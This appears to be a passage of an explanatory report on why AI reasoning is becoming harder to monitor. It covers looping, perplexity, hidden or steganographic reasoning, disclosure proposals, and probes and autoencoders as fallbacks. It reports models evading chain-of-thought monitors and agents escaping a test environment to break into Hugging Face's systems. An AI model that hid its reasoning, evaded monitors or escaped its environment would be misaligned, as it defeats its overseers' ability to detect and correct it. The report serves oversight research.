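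It also isn't settled how much of Astra's lower monitorability comes from the looping. Redwood Research calls the cause unclear but thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. OpenAI is quite confident that architecture doesn't explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought, as the previous section described. These claims are about different abilities, and a model could gain the ability to reason silently from its architecture and control over its chain of thought from its training. A cleaner test would train two models on the same data, one looped and one not, and compare how much reasoning each leaves unwritten.

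In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, the first two names on the 2025 position paper on monitorability. The three believe they were dismissed for campaigning to keep AI reasoning readable. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information in breach of its policies, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.

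### OpenAI's study of what makes reasoning harder to monitor

On 10 November, OpenAI published its own account of the causes, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). The paper examines two proxies: how much a model can do without a chain of thought, and how well it can control the chain when it writes one. According to Inc. Russia, the study covers changes in training from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

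Two causes improve what a model can do without writing. One is the architecture, or at least some changes to it. The other is lower perplexity in the base model, the network that results from the initial training on text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and developers usually report its logarithm:

log-perplexity = −(average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its recent models. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token has risen from 37% to about 45%. The increase is small on average, but much of it probably comes from hard tokens, since many of the others were already easy to predict.

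As networks get better at predicting text, they plausibly also do more reasoning without writing it down. Human writing often gives results without the working, such as the answer in the back of a textbook, the move a chess player chose, or the line of code that fixes a bug. A network that can work out these results internally will predict them better, so its initial training rewards it for doing so.

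draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that base models with lower perplexity lead to models that can do more without a chain of thought. A correlation like this can't isolate the cause, since newer models also tend to have more parameters, more data and better designs. For a forecast that hardly matters, though, because developers try to lower perplexity in every generation.

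The opaque serial depth of ordinary transformers has grown slowly, but this finding weakens the case that their silent reasoning will grow slowly too, because a network can learn to make better use of the depth it has. A promise never to loop layers or use latent steps would prevent the most extreme outcome, but reasoning could still gradually disappear from the text.

Later stages of training can change the other proxy. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over its chain of thought, and so can training on text from other models. The second result fits Sheffield and colleagues' concern about distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. A shallow model trained on a deeper one's output might learn skills it couldn't have developed by itself. Their most worrying example is steganography, which means hiding messages in ordinary-looking text.

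OpenAI describes both proxies as imperfect. For example, a model that can solve a puzzle silently might still write out a long plan. Inc. Russia reports that in some tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past monitors. Even so, OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they get more intelligent. This conclusion is more credible because OpenAI has a commercial incentive to say the opposite about its own products.

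There is similar early evidence about the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that it evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. He expects this kind of monitoring to lose most of its value where it matters, but accepts that monitors that see both reasoning and actions could, for now, still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

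### Disclosure and limits

Redwood Research wants companies to track and publish the opaque serial depth of their models. This seems easy to do, because the figure takes little effort to calculate. Publishing it would replace vague assurances such as "within a factor of two" with a number that outsiders could compare across models. It would also reveal something about a company's designs, which is presumably why companies hesitate. A company that trains a model on the output of a deeper one should disclose that too, because the new model's own depth wouldn't show it.

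Depth can't replace tests of the text itself. *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers build standard monitorability tests and publish the results. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators: how natural the text is, how faithful it is, how well a monitor detects misbehaviour, and how much the text helps the monitor. Its audit found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind discloses all four. Building on OpenAI's study, draganover asks every leading company to publish how its models' silent abilities change with perplexity.

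Disclosure lets people track the decline in monitorability but does not stop it. In an open letter, the three former OpenAI researchers argue for a firmer rule, that companies should not go ahead with developments that further reduce monitorability as long as they rely on it for safety. An advantage of this rule is that it puts the burden on the developer. But if OpenAI's results are right, almost any improvement in the base model would reduce monitorability, so the rule would either stop ordinary progress or need a threshold that nobody has yet agreed on.

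According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They wouldn't cross these limits until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. He expects current methods of checking alignment to get worse, and thinks AI-driven research could produce an "avalanche" of advances in initial training as early as 2027.

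His proposal deals with the cause that a ban on looping would miss. However, perplexity depends on the text used to measure it, so companies would need a common test set and a way to check each other's results. The limit is also indirect. A model could stay under it and still lose readability through looping, reinforcement learning or latent steps, so an agreement would need to cap depth too.

Either kind of limit costs money, because a smaller model that reasons for longer, as in Guan and colleagues' tests, uses more computing power on every request. A company that alone accepted this cost would be at a disadvantage, which is the best argument for a shared commitment.

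Training might recover some of the lost information. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its own output. This is measured by mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. No monitor takes part in this stage, so the model isn't directly learning to fool one. Monitorability improved in all three models tested. Their reasoning had become less monitorable before this stage, in one case because training had compressed it and in another because the model had trained against a monitor.

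The results are encouraging, but mutual information doesn't depend on what words mean to people. If a model consistently swapped every word for another, its text would be just as informative by this measure but much harder to read. That didn't happen in these experiments, where actual monitors performed better, but it might under heavier training. Even an informative chain of thought can't show what a looped model works out and never needs to express.

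### Reading the internal states

If a model doesn't write its reasoning down, researchers have to look for it inside the network. Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues presented in May 2026, are meant to translate that reasoning into words. An autoencoder compresses its input into another form and then rebuilds the input from that form. In this case, it compresses a set of the network's activations into text. If it can rebuild the activations accurately from the text, the text must contain much of the information they held.

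This would be very useful for latent reasoning, because a person could read a description of each step. But this training rewards text from which a network can rebuild the activations, and a private code might do that better than plain English. Sheffield and colleagues therefore do not count the output as readable if developers have strongly optimised it for reconstruction. Otherwise, a company could convert a latent reasoner's states into words and back at every step and claim that the model reasoned in English.

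An autoencoder's text can still be good evidence if researchers check it. They could edit an internal state, much as they would edit an agent's notes, and see whether the answer changes to match the new description. If it doesn't, the translation might be wrong, or the model might not have been using that state.

An activation probe is a small classifier that learns to recognise a pattern in a network's activations, such as one that usually accompanies cheating. It can't explain a plan, but it can run on every step and doesn't need the model to write anything. OpenAI now uses probes as its first layer of monitoring, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Other models then examine the reasoning and tool calls, and investigative agents can review the whole transcript before deciding whether a person should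 step in.

OpenAI tested the combined system on recorded activity from July 2026, when its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In this test, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in. In a separate incident in September, a model reached the live internet during training. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later.

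These response times are impressive, but OpenAI built the system after the July attack and knew what it was looking for in the replay. The agents had also left long chains of thought, from which investigators learned much of what they know about the attack. The replay therefore can't show how quickly the probes would have raised an alert if the agents had written nothing.
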